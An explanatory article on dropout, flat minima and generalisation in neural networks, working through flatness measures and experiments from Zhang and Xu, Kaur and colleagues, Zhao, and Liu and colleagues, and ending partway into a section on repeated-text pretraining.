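# Dropout, flat minima and generalisation when training loss reaches zero

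## What do dropout, zero training loss and a flat minimum mean?

Dropout is a method for training neural networks that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every training step. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to do well on its training data and badly on new data. Dropout often improves results on new data even when the network fits its training data almost perfectly with or without it. This is puzzling because the fit is nearly the same in both cases, so it can't explain the improvement. One proposed explanation is that dropout may lead training to "flat" solutions, where small changes to the network barely affect how well it fits the training data.

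### Training a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias, which also counts as a weight), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. For a prediction f and a right answer y, the squared loss is ½(f − y)².

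Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and each step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the learning rate, from the weights. Full-batch training computes the gradient from all the training examples. Minibatch training, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates it from a small random sample at each step, which makes the estimate noisy. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives the typical sample size as 32 to 512 examples. Dropout also adds noise, and when an experiment uses both, their effects are hard to separate. Zhang, Zhou and Xu (2021) avoided this problem in *Dropout in training neural networks* by using full-batch gradient descent.

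Generalisation is how well the trained network does on data it did not train on. The usual measure is test accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the network classifies correctly.

### One step of dropout

During training, dropout randomly sets some of a layer's outputs to zero. Each unit stays on with probability p, the keep probability, and its output is multiplied by 1/p. With probability 1 − p, the drop rate, its output becomes zero. A unit with output h has an average output of p × h/p + (1 − p) × 0 = h, the same as without dropout. After training, all units stay on. The pattern of on and off units is called the mask. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) drew a new mask for every training example, so a network of n units becomes a collection of 2ⁿ possible "thinned" networks that share weights. They left the outputs unscaled during training and multiplied the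 weights by p afterwards, but showed that the 1/p version is equivalent if the learning rate and starting weights are adjusted to match.

In the software library PyTorch, the p in *Dropout* is the probability of switching a unit off. Zhang and colleagues use p for the probability of keeping a unit but call it the "dropout rate", so their rate of 0.8 switches off one unit in five. Below, p is the keep probability.

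A layer of four units is enough to work through a step by hand. Suppose that on some training example the units have outputs 1, 2, 1 and 2, and that the network's prediction is their sum weighted by 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The prediction is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1. Let the right answer also be 1, so the full network fits this example exactly. Now apply dropout with p = 0.5, and let the mask keep the first and third units:

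- The scaled outputs are 2, 0, 2 and 0, so the prediction is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2.
- The prediction is too high by 0.2, and the squared loss is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02.
- The slope for each output weight is the error times the unit's scaled output: 0.4 for the first and third weights, zero for the other two.
- With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight falls from 0.2 to 0.16 and the third from 0.4 to 0.36.

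(A real step would also change the weights in earlier layers.) With all four units on again, the prediction is 0.92 and the loss is 0.0032, so one training step with dropout has moved the network away from a perfect fit.

### Which loss is zero?

The dropout-on training loss is the loss under a random mask, which in the example is 0.02 before the step. The dropout-off training loss is the loss of the full network, which is zero before the step. Averaged over all sixteen masks, the dropout-on loss at the starting weights is 0.14, so it can be well above zero even when the dropout-off loss is zero. Gradient descent with dropout follows the slopes of the dropout-on loss, but people use the full network after training.

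Training error is the share of training examples that the network classifies wrongly. It can be zero while the loss is still well above zero. Classification networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss. The network produces a score for each class, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability for the right class. With two classes, if the right class's score exceeds the other's by a margin m, the loss on that example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A margin of 0.1 already gives the right classification, but the loss is still 0.64. The loss falls to 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and to 0.000045 at 10. It would reach zero only at an infinite margin, which finite weights can't produce.

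In the dropout experiments, "zero training loss" is shorthand for a loss close to zero, because Zhang and colleagues always used cross-entropy, which never reaches exactly zero. *Implicit Regularization of Dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) describes the training losses of two pairs of networks, trained with and without dropout, as "all close to zero". These are dropout-off losses. Training with dropout is a separate reason for a small remaining loss, because it minimises something other than the dropout-off loss. The zero-loss set contains all weight settings at which the full network fits the training data exactly. It strictly exists only for losses such as the squared loss. For cross-entropy, it is an idealisation of the region where the loss is tiny.

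### Many perfect fits

For a network with a single output, zero training loss puts one condition on the weights per training example. With more weights than examples, the weights can usually vary while the loss stays at zero. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) states that with N weights and n data points, N > n, the zero-loss set is usually a surface of dimension N − n. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) extends this to b outputs, where the dimension is N − bn. The result assumes a smooth activation function and squared loss, and it may require an arbitrarily small change to the data. The zero-loss set could also be empty, though not if the last hidden layer has more units than there are data points.

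A network with one input, 1,000 smooth hidden units and one output has 3,000 parameters, because each hidden unit has an input weight, a bias and an output weight. The parameter settings that fit ten data points perfectly form a surface of 2,990 dimensions. The theorem does not cover ReLU units, which are not smooth, but networks that use them can also have infinitely many perfect fits. Zhang and Xu give an example with two ReLU units and two data points, in which infinitely many pairs of contributions from the units add up to the right answers.

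These fits agree on the training data but can make different predictions on new data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that networks have enough weights to fit even random labels. A network that has done so is useless on new data. They also trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then computed the loss of all three on the 1% sample. All three looked acceptable by that measure, although the networks trained on more data had much higher test accuracy, so the training loss on that sample could not have identified the best one. Something other than training loss has to select a good fit, and the training method is a likely candidate because it determines which of the many fits the network ends up with.

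### The flat-minimum hypothesis

Researchers have suggested since the 1990s that the shape of the loss around a solution might distinguish good fits from bad ones. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed an algorithm that looks for a large connected region of weights over which the error stays roughly constant. They argued that a weight that can move a good deal without harm can be recorded in a few digits, and that a network with a shorter description is simpler and should overfit less. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2016 to explain why large minibatches gave worse test accuracy than small ones. They trained six networks with both batch sizes. For one of these, a deep image classifier, both sizes gave 99.99% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 89.2% with small batches and 87.3% with large ones.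 By their measure, the large-batch solution was about a hundred times sharper. Later evidence has been mixed. Some comparisons support the hypothesis, but Fan and colleagues, among others, have found counterexamples.

### Measuring flatness

Flatness is how little the training loss rises when the weights move away from the solution. Several measures of flatness exist, and they can give conflicting results.

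Two of the measures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The Hessian trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and a smaller trace means a flatter minimum. Zhang and Xu note that, for the squared loss at an exact fit, the trace equals the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. In this case, the trace measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the predictions.

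The smallest useful example is a network with two weights, f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), and a single training example, x = 1, y = 1. For positive w₁ the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. At any point on the curve, the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 1. Its eigenvalues are 0 along the curve and w₁² + w₂² perpendicular to it. The trace and the largest eigenvalue are equal here because only one eigenvalue is nonzero, but in a larger network they differ.

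Both measures are 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), but the two networks compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. This operation, called rescaling, can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for the Hessian's largest eigenvalue in one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. They also showed that rescaling can manipulate the trace. A difference in either measure between two trained networks may therefore reflect only the sizes of their weights.

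The loss profile along a filter-normalised direction is an attempt to deal with this. A loss profile is a plot of the training loss as the weights move along a straight line, L(α) = loss at θ + αd, where θ is the trained solution, d a direction and α the distance along it. To choose the direction, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, draw a random number from a normal distribution for every weight. They group these numbers by filter, which is the set of weights that feeds one unit or one channel of an image network, and scale each group to the same length as the trained weights of that filter. A step of α = 0.1 therefore moves each filter by a tenth of its own length.

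In the two-weight network each weight is its own filter, so the normalised direction can only be (w₁, w₂) or (w₁, −w₂), up to an overall sign. The profiles are ½((1 + α)² − 1)² in the one case and ½α⁴ in the other, and the weights have dropped out of both:

| Weights | Hessian trace | Largest eigenvalue | Loss at α = 0.1 along (w₁, w₂) | Loss at α = 0.1 along (w₁, −w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.022 | 0.00005 |
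| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0.022 | 0.00005 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 100.01 | 0.022 | 0.00005 |

Rescaling no longer affects the result, but the choice of direction changes it by a factor of about 440, so a profile along one line is best read as one sample. *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) describes this dependence on the randomly drawn direction as a significant limitation of the method.

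The correction for rescaling is also only partial in bigger networks. Zhang and Xu treat each layer of a fully connected network as a single filter, whereas Li and colleagues treat each unit separately. With Zhang and Xu's grouping, enlarging one unit's input weights enlarges the perturbation for every unit in its layer. Li and colleagues' grouping does not fully correct for rescaling either, because a unit's output weight shares a filter with the output weights of other units, so shrinking that weight alone does not shrink the noise on it in proportion. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes the general problem of unit-by-unit rescaling as unsolved.

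Two older measures use the loss across a whole neighbourhood of the solution instead of along a line. Keskar and colleagues found the highest loss in a small box around the solution, then divided its rise above the solution's loss by one plus the solution's loss. For small boxes, this largely tracks the largest eigenvalue. The 1997 definition suggests measuring the volume of the connected region around the solution where the loss stays below some threshold. But Dinh and colleagues showed that for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks this volume is infinite at every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers, so it can't rank those minima by flatness.

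Zhang and colleagues define interval flatness as the width, along a given direction, of the interval around the solution where the loss stays below twice its minimum. They report that the choice of 2 as the factor makes little difference. Feng and Tu, who used the measure earlier to study minibatch noise, set the threshold at e ≈ 2.718 times the minimum, according to *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022).

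Because the threshold is twice the minimum loss, interval flatness depends on that minimum as well as on the curvature. If the loss along the line is L₀ + ½λα², the width is 2√(2L₀/λ). With λ = 2, the width is 0.2 for a minimum loss of 0.01, but only 0.02 for a minimum loss of 0.0001. At a loss of exactly zero, as in the two-weight example, the threshold is also zero and the measure breaks down. It works only when some loss remains, as it always does with cross-entropy, and it compares two networks fairly only when their remaining losses are similar.

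## Does dropout find flatter minima when training loss is close to zero?

The evidence mostly points to yes, but it comes from fairly small networks and datasets, and the size of the effect is uncertain. In the most direct comparison, Zhang and Xu trained four networks with and without dropout and plotted the training loss around each solution. Two of the four, a digit classifier and an image classifier, fit their training data almost perfectly either way. In both cases the loss rose more slowly around the solution found with dropout. (The other two, a ResNet-20 and a transformer, did not reach zero training error with dropout.)

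### The two networks

The digit classifier has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and ten outputs. It has about 1.86 million weights, roughly three times the 600,000 conditions it would have to meet to fit the 60,000 MNIST training images exactly. The image classifier is VGG-9, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. It was trained on the first 2,048 images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

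| | Digit classifier (MNIST) | VGG-9 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep probability | 0.8 after the first hidden layer, 0.5 after the second | 0.8 after the pooling layers |
| Optimiser | Adam | Full-batch gradient descent with Nesterov momentum |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.1, divided by 10 at epochs 150, 225 and 275 |
| Test accuracy with dropout | 98.7% | 60.6% |
| Test accuracy without dropout | 98.1% | 59.2% |

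Adam is a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Nesterov momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Pooling layers shrink the image by summarising neighbouring values. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Full-batch training takes one step per epoch, so VGG-9's 300 epochs were only 300 steps.

Full-batch training keeps minibatch noise out of the comparison, but it makes every step computationally demanding. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for using only 2,048 images for VGG-9 and for leaving out larger datasets such as ImageNet. They don't give a batch size in the set-up for the digit classifier, but they state that they trained all their networks without minibatches.

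This design isolates the effect of dropout by comparing training with dropout to training with no noise. Most people train with minibatches, and in experiments by Keskar and colleagues, small minibatches led to flatter minima than large ones. Dropout may therefore make less difference to flatness in ordinary training than it did here.

### Measuring the loss around each solution

Zhang and Xu measure flatness with the filter-normalised loss profile described earlier. They switch dropout off, add α times the scaled random direction to the weights, and compute the training loss for a range of positive and negative values of α.

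Suppose a filter has two weights, 3 and 4, so its length (the square root of the sum of squares) is 5. If the random numbers are 0.6 and −0.8, their length is 1, and scaling turns them into 3 and −4. At α = 0.1, the weights become 3.3 and 3.6. In VGG-9 each convolutional filter gets its own scaling, but in the digit classifier a whole layer counts as one filter.

The networks trained with dropout had flatter profiles for both architectures. Zhang and Xu found the same in a smaller test, with a two-layer ReLU network of 1,000 hidden units fitted to points from a simple function of one variable. They plot the profiles but give no number for the width or curvature, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

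### How strong is the comparison?

A profile along a random line is closely related to the Hessian trace. Near a minimum, the loss at distance α is about L(0) + ½α²c, where c is the curvature along the line. Averaged over all random directions, the curvature is

c̄ = Σ (r²/n) × T,

where the sum runs over the filters, r is the length of a filter's weights, n is the number of weights in it, and T is its share of the Hessian trace. Since r²/n is the mean square of the filter's weights, a network can have a flatter average profile because its curvatures are smaller or because its weights are smaller.

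The curvature along a single line can differ a lot from this average. Suppose that ten equally large eigenvalues, all within one filter, make up nearly all of the trace. The curvature along a random line then has a standard deviation of √(2/10), or 45%, of its mean. With a thousand such eigenvalues, it would be only 4.5%. A twofold difference between two profiles could easily arise by chance with ten eigenvalues, but not with a thousand. Zhang and Xu describe one random direction per network and do not report how much the profiles vary between draws. Averaging over many directions would show whether the difference between profiles is due to chance.

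Differences in the remaining training loss can also affect flatness, because these networks used the cross-entropy loss, whose curvature shrinks along with the loss itself. With two classes and a large margin, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is almost equal to the loss. A network with a remaining loss of 0.0001 can therefore be about ten times flatter than one with a loss of 0.001, even if changes to the weights affect the margins equally in both. Zhang and Xu do not give the remaining losses. Lower losses in the dropout-trained networks could account for some of their flatness, while higher losses would mean that the comparison understates the effect of dropout.

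The gaps in test accuracy are small. Dropout cut the digit classifier's error rate from 1.9% to 1.3%, almost a third fewer mistakes, and VGG-9's from 40.8% to 39.4%, about 3% fewer. If both tests used the standard 10,000 test images, and the networks with and without dropout made independent mistakes, the standard errors of these gaps are about 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points. The VGG-9 gap is only about twice its standard error. These standard errors account only for the random choice of test images. Different starting weights or dropout masks could also change the result.

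Neither the profiles nor these accuracies come with error bars or results from several random seeds, so readers can't tell how much they vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues answered "N/A" to the question about error bars in the 2021 version's checklist. The 2024 journal version by Zhang and Xu gives the same accuracies, again without error bars, although it averages a different experiment over ten runs. The three versions therefore count as one piece of evidence.

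They also do not compare Hessian eigenvalues or the Hessian trace between networks trained with and without dropout. The 2021 version does compute eigenvalues, but to check whether dropout noise is larger in directions where the loss curves more. For the digit task, it does this on a much smaller network and only for the parameters between the two 50-unit hidden layers. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (2023), which Zhang and Xu wrote with two colleagues, makes the same kind of comparison between noise and curvature.

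*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) points out that Hutchinson's method can estimate the trace of the Hessian with little computation. The method multiplies the Hessian by a vector of random +1s and −1s, takes the inner product of the result with the same vector, and averages over many such vectors. In a large network, this avoids computing the full matrix. For the two-weight network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) at (1, 1), all four entries of the Hessian are 1. The vector (1, 1) gives 4 and the vector (1, −1) gives 0, so the average is 2, which is the trace. Rescaling can still change the trace, so the trace would be most useful alongside the normalised profiles.

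### Independent measurements

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, provide some of the missing evidence. They trained networks with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and applied dropout to both layers. Unlike Zhang and Xu, they used minibatches. They varied the drop rate, learning rate and batch size, and stopped each run at 99% training accuracy. They then computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue with dropout switched off, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

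The largest eigenvalue was lower at higher drop rates for every learning rate and in both batch-size regimes. Dropout therefore led to flatter minima by this measure, even when minibatches already added noise. Test accuracy improved slightly up to a drop rate of 0.2 but got worse at excessive rates, although the eigenvalue kept falling.

Kaur and colleagues compared drop rates at a fixed learning rate. This matters because changing the learning rate along with dropout could produce a difference in flatness that had nothing to do with dropout. They note that full-batch gradient descent quickly leaves regions where the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and in practice spends most of training where the eigenvalue is close to that value. The value is 20 at η = 0.1 and 200 at η = 0.01.

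The networks in this experiment still misclassified 1% of their training images, and their remaining losses may have differed between drop rates. The eigenvalue was calculated on a subset of the training data to save computation. It is also sensitive to rescaling, so part of the decrease may reflect smaller weights. The normalised profiles partly correct for rescaling and give the same result, so rescaling is less likely to explain the whole effect.

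Other methods for reducing overfitting do not always lead to flatter minima. Kaur and colleagues cite experiments by Diego Granziol in which a penalty on the squared weights led to solutions with a larger top eigenvalue that still did well on new data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that networks trained with weight decay, which also shrinks the weights, or with altered copies of the training images can be sharper than networks trained without these methods but generalise better. So we cannot conclude that dropout leads to flatter minima just because it reduces overfitting.

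### When dropout makes little difference

Zhao (2021), in *Regularization Effect of Dropout*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, found that the effect depends on the amount of training data. The thesis starts from the shape of the dropout-on loss. Suppose dropout acts on a single weight w with keep probability p, and g is the original loss. The average dropout-on loss is then

p × g(w/p) + (1 − p) × g(0).

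If g has a dip at w = 1, the averaged loss has one at w = p. With p = 0.5, the dip is half as deep and half as wide. Zhao argues that sharp minima therefore stand out less, and that training with dropout is less likely to end in one. But in this one-weight case, the curvature at the bottom of the dip doubles to g″/p, so the dip is shallower without being flatter in the Hessian sense. With several weights, the average also includes losses with only some of the weights set to zero, and the curvature can increase or decrease.

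Zhao then plotted the loss under dropout of a real network on Fashion-MNIST while changing one weight between −1.5 and 1.5, using 100 random masks. With all units on, one minimum was much lower than its neighbours, but at a drop rate of 0.75 it was only slightly lower. The network was trained on full batches without dropout, so these curves show how dropout changes the loss around an existing solution. They do not measure the flatness of solutions that dropout training finds.

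A separate experiment in the thesis does measure this. For each setting, Zhao trained 100 ReLU networks with two hidden layers, of either 10 or 100 units each, on 10 to 10,000 artificial examples. Only one of the ten features in each example carried information about the class. The keep probability was 0.5 for the inputs and both hidden layers. To measure sharpness, Zhao multiplied each layer's share of the Hessian trace by the sum of the layer's squared weights, took the square root, and added the results across layers. In the two-weight network above, this measure is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so this kind of rescaling does not affect it. In wider networks it corrects for rescaling a whole layer, but not for rescaling individual units.

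Without dropout, sharpness rose with the number of training examples, peaked and then fell quickly, whereas with dropout it seemed to fall throughout. The difference was large around the peak but small elsewhere, including on the smallest datasets. Zhao explains the result on small datasets by saying that a network can fit a few examples with a simple function, so training need not end in a sharp minimum even without dropout. The peak came at a larger dataset size for the wider network, which suggests that the range of dataset sizes where dropout makes a large difference to sharpness depends on the network as well as the data.

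These results apply only partly to networks with near-zero training loss. The two classes overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would be right only about 69% of the time. A network must therefore memorise many exceptions to fit all its training examples, and Zhao concludes that the networks could not do this on the largest datasets. On the smallest datasets, where a near-perfect fit is easiest, dropout made little difference to sharpness.

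## What happens when training error stays above zero?

Dropout can still help a lot when a network does not fit its training data perfectly, but it is harder to tell whether dropout leads to flatter minima. In Zhang and Xu's comparison, test accuracy improved most for the two networks that did not reach zero training error with dropout, a ResNet-20 and a small transformer. Both also had flatter loss profiles with dropout. However, the solutions with and without dropout may have had quite different training losses, and at least one of the networks trained without dropout did unusually badly.

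### The two harder networks

ResNet-20 is a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry the input of each block of layers past the block. Zhang and Xu trained it on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They trained the transformer, a tiny version of the architecture behind current language models, to translate between English and German. For this they used the first 2,048 sentence pairs of Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 image captions.

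| | ResNet-20 (CIFAR-100) | Transformer (Multi30k) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep probability | 0.8 after the convolutional layers | 0.9 after each sub-layer and on the input embeddings |
| Optimiser | Full-batch gradient descent | Full-batch Adam |
| Training steps | 1,200 | 10,000 |
| Test accuracy with dropout | 54.7% | 49.3% |
| Test accuracy without dropout | 34.1% | 34.7% |

The gains are 20.6 and 14.6 percentage points, far too large to come from the random choice of test examples. The two networks that fit their data almost perfectly gained 0.6 and 1.4 points. The transformer's accuracy is hard to compare with other work because it is not a BLEU score, the usual measure of translation quality. It is probably the share of words predicted correctly.

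The ResNet's small number of weights helps explain why it did not fit its data. ResNet-20 has fewer than 0.3 million weights, while an exact fit to 50,000 images with 100 outputs each would have to meet 5 million conditions. The digit classifier had about three times as many weights as conditions. Zero training error is easier to reach than an exact fit, but it is still harder to reach with so few weights per condition.

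### Minima at different heights

For the digit classifier and VGG-9, training loss was close to zero with and without dropout. For the two harder networks, Zhang and Xu give no figures for training loss or error, so a difference between two profiles may partly reflect how well each network fits its data.

If all the output weights of a 100-class network are zero, the network gives every class a probability of 1%, and its loss is log 100, or about 4.6. Changing the weights in earlier layers doesn't affect the loss, so the profile for those layers is perfectly flat, even though the network's predictions are no better than chance. A network that has learned only a little can have a fairly flat profile for a similar reason.

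A poorer fit can also make a minimum sharper. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the wrong class. This curvature rises from about 0.01 at a loss of 0.01 to 0.25 at a loss of 0.69, then falls to about 0.01 at a loss of 4.6. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how well the two networks fit, which we don't know for either pair.

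Interval flatness also depends directly on the minimum loss L₀, because its threshold is 2L₀. This can distort a comparison between two networks whose loss along a line is L₀ + ½λα²:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum loss L₀ | 0.05 | 1 |
| Curvature λ | 10 | 50 |
| Loss at α = 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| Width where the loss is below 2L₀ | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Width where the loss rises by less than 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

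Network B's loss curves five times as strongly as network A's and rises five times as much at α = 0.1. But B's interval flatness is twice as large, so B is flatter by that measure. If the limit on the rise in loss is fixed instead, A is flatter.

Zhang and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they used interval flatness to compare directions around a single solution, where the minimum loss is the same. They compared training with and without dropout by plotting profiles. The height of a minimum does not change how much its profile rises, but a reader who judges the rise relative to the starting loss would make the same mistake as in the table.

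Label smoothing keeps the transformer's training loss well above zero. It lowers the target probability for the correct word from 100% and spreads the difference over the other words. Zhang and Xu do not state how much smoothing they used, but with a target of 90% and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the lowest possible loss is about 1.25. A transformer could therefore predict every training word correctly and still have a large training loss.

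Another difficulty is that training with dropout minimises the loss with dropout on, while the profiles show the loss with dropout off. The solution therefore may not be a minimum of the plotted loss, especially when the fit is poor. A fairer test would save copies of both networks during training and compare copies that have the same loss with dropout off. Kaur and colleagues came closer to this by stopping every run at 99% training accuracy.

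### How good are the baselines?

A ResNet-20 typically reaches 65% to 70% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when trained with the usual minibatches, higher learning rate, and randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Zhang and Xu's network without dropout reached only about half that accuracy, and the one with dropout also fell well short. The 20.6-point gap between the two networks therefore shows how much dropout helped under a weak training method, and it would probably be much smaller under a better one.

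The number of steps may be part of the reason. With minibatches of 128 images, one pass through CIFAR-100 takes 391 steps, so 1,200 steps would be only about three passes. Full-batch gradients are less noisy, but the learning rate of 0.01 was low. The network without dropout may have learned too little in so few steps, or it may have memorised its training images and done badly on new ones. Its training accuracy would show which is more likely.

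The transformer's baseline has a different weakness. It trained on 2,048 sentence pairs, about 7% of Multi30k, and went through them 10,000 times, so it could easily have overfit. Zhang and Xu describe a fixed number of steps and do not mention stopping when results on held-out sentences were best, which might have narrowed the gap.

Zhang and Xu's ResNet profile also covers only the weights of the first convolutional layer in the first block. In the standard design, this layer has 2,304 weights (16 filters of 144 each), less than 1% of the network's total. The loss could be flat with respect to these weights and sharp with respect to the rest.

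In the 2021 version, Zhang and colleagues say they similarly restricted the transformer's profile to the matrix that computes the "queries" in one attention layer of the decoder. With their dimensions, this matrix has about 4,000 weights. The later version doesn't mention this restriction, so it is unclear how much of the transformer its profile covers. The two cases are good evidence that dropout can help networks with remaining training error, but they only weakly support the claim that it leads them to flatter minima overall.

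### When a network underfits

Training error above zero can mean that a network underfits, meaning it has not learned enough from its data. But a network can also overfit while its training error is well above zero. Dropout affects these two cases differently.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, studied both on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The best drop rate fell as they added data or made the network smaller, and was sometimes zero. They then trained small networks of 5 to 20 million weights in three ways: without dropout, with a drop rate of 0.1 throughout, and with "early dropout", which fades out over the first 50 of 300 epochs. The table gives test accuracy, with the final training loss in brackets.

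| Network | No dropout | Dropout throughout | Early dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.9% (3.443) | 67.9% (3.885) | 74.3% (3.394) |
| Mixer-S | 71.0% (3.635) | 67.1% (4.058) | 71.3% (3.591) |
| Swin-F | 74.3% (3.411) | 71.6% (3.717) | 74.7% (3.378) |

Dropout throughout training worsened both training loss and accuracy in all three networks. Early dropout improved both, raising accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the gains are small but fairly consistent. ViT-T still gained 0.4 points when Liu and colleagues doubled the training time and altered the images less.

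Their explanation concerns the direction of the gradients. For each minibatch gradient, they computed ½(1 − cos φ), where φ is its angle to the gradient over the whole training set with dropout off. This "gradient direction error" is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the error was lower with dropout, even though dropout adds randomness. Averaged over the first 1,500 steps, it was 13.6% lower for ViT-T. Later in training, dropout increased the error.

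Dropout biases the gradient, because the average gradient of the thinned networks differs from that of the full network. Liu and colleagues suggest that, early in training, a reduction in gradient variance more than makes up for this bias. If so, early dropout should help less with larger minibatches, whose gradients are already close to the gradient over the whole dataset. Indeed, the benefit disappeared when they doubled the batch size from 4,096 to 8,192. Their explanation fits less well with the training loss, which was no lower than the baseline while early dropout was on, even when measured with all units active, and fell below it only afterwards.

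They also measured flatness by plotting the loss around ViT-T solutions with and without early dropout and averaging the absolute difference in loss between neighbouring points. Adding a constant to the loss does not change this measure, so the height of the minimum has no direct effect on it. The average was 0.250 with early dropout and 0.258 without, and they concluded that flatter regions may not explain the better accuracy.

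This is only one comparison, and dropout was off for the last 250 epochs, so an earlier effect on flatness could have faded. They did not report the same measure for dropout throughout training, so we don't know whether standard dropout flattened the minimum while reducing accuracy, as high drop rates did in Kaur and colleagues' experiments.

Larger networks on the same data behaved differently. For ViT-B, Liu and colleagues used stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that switches off whole blocks. Accuracy was 77.0% without it, 81.6% with it throughout, and 82.3% when they turned it on only after the first 50 epochs. The final training loss was 2.255 without stochastic depth and 2.817 with it throughout. Random switching-off thus helped a network whose training loss was far above zero. (The altered training images and label smoothing account for part of these high losses.)

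Liu and colleagues call a network underfitting if it does better without dropout and overfitting if it does better with it. By this definition, standard dropout can never help an underfitting network, so the labels alone can't be used to predict when dropout will help. The experiments with data and network size are more informative because they show that the best drop rate falls as overfitting becomes less likely.

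### Language models that see each text once

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict missing or following words in a large collection of text. With enough text, a model can train on each passage only once. Every minibatch is then new to the model, so the loss just before each step estimates the loss on unseen text, and dropout has little overfitting to reduce.

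In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested dropout in this setting. They trained BERT, which fills in hidden words, and Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, which predict the next word, with keep probabilities of 1 (no dropout), 0.9 and 0.7. The models trained without dropout had lower loss on held-out text and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and marginally better on a test of logical inference. For the larger Pythia model, they also compared keep probabilities of 1, 0.85 and 0.7 over three seeds, and the loss was higher the more units they switched off.

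Early dropout also made these models worse, although it did not harm the small image classifiers. The Pythia runs used batches of only 32 and 4 sequences, so if early dropout works by reducing minibatch noise, it should have helped more here. The schedule could be one reason for the difference, since Liu, Bauer and Manning kept dropout on for the first 35% of training and then turned it off abruptly. But a constant rate followed by an abrupt stop also worked on ImageNet. The dropout rate may matter more, since early dropout was sensitive to it in the ImageNet experiments.

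The paper shows the language-model losses only in plots. It gives 1.5 million training steps for Pythia in one place and roughly 220,000 in another, so it is unclear how much text the models saw. The experiments also did not measure flatness. The results support omitting dropout from single-epoch pretraining, but they do not support any particular explanation of why it hurts.

### When the text repeats

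Developers are running short of new high-quality text, and recent studies have therefore trained models on the same text many times. Overfitting then returns. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that the training loss kept falling while the validation loss, measured on held-out text, reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found the minimum at epoch 16 for a model with 150 million weights and 75 million tokens of text. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads.)

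Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) test dropout under these conditions most directly, in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*. They trained a model with 0.6 billion weights for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. Without dropout, its validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 28 epochs. In one further run they applied dropout with a keep probability of 0.9 to the fully connected layers, and in another they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5.

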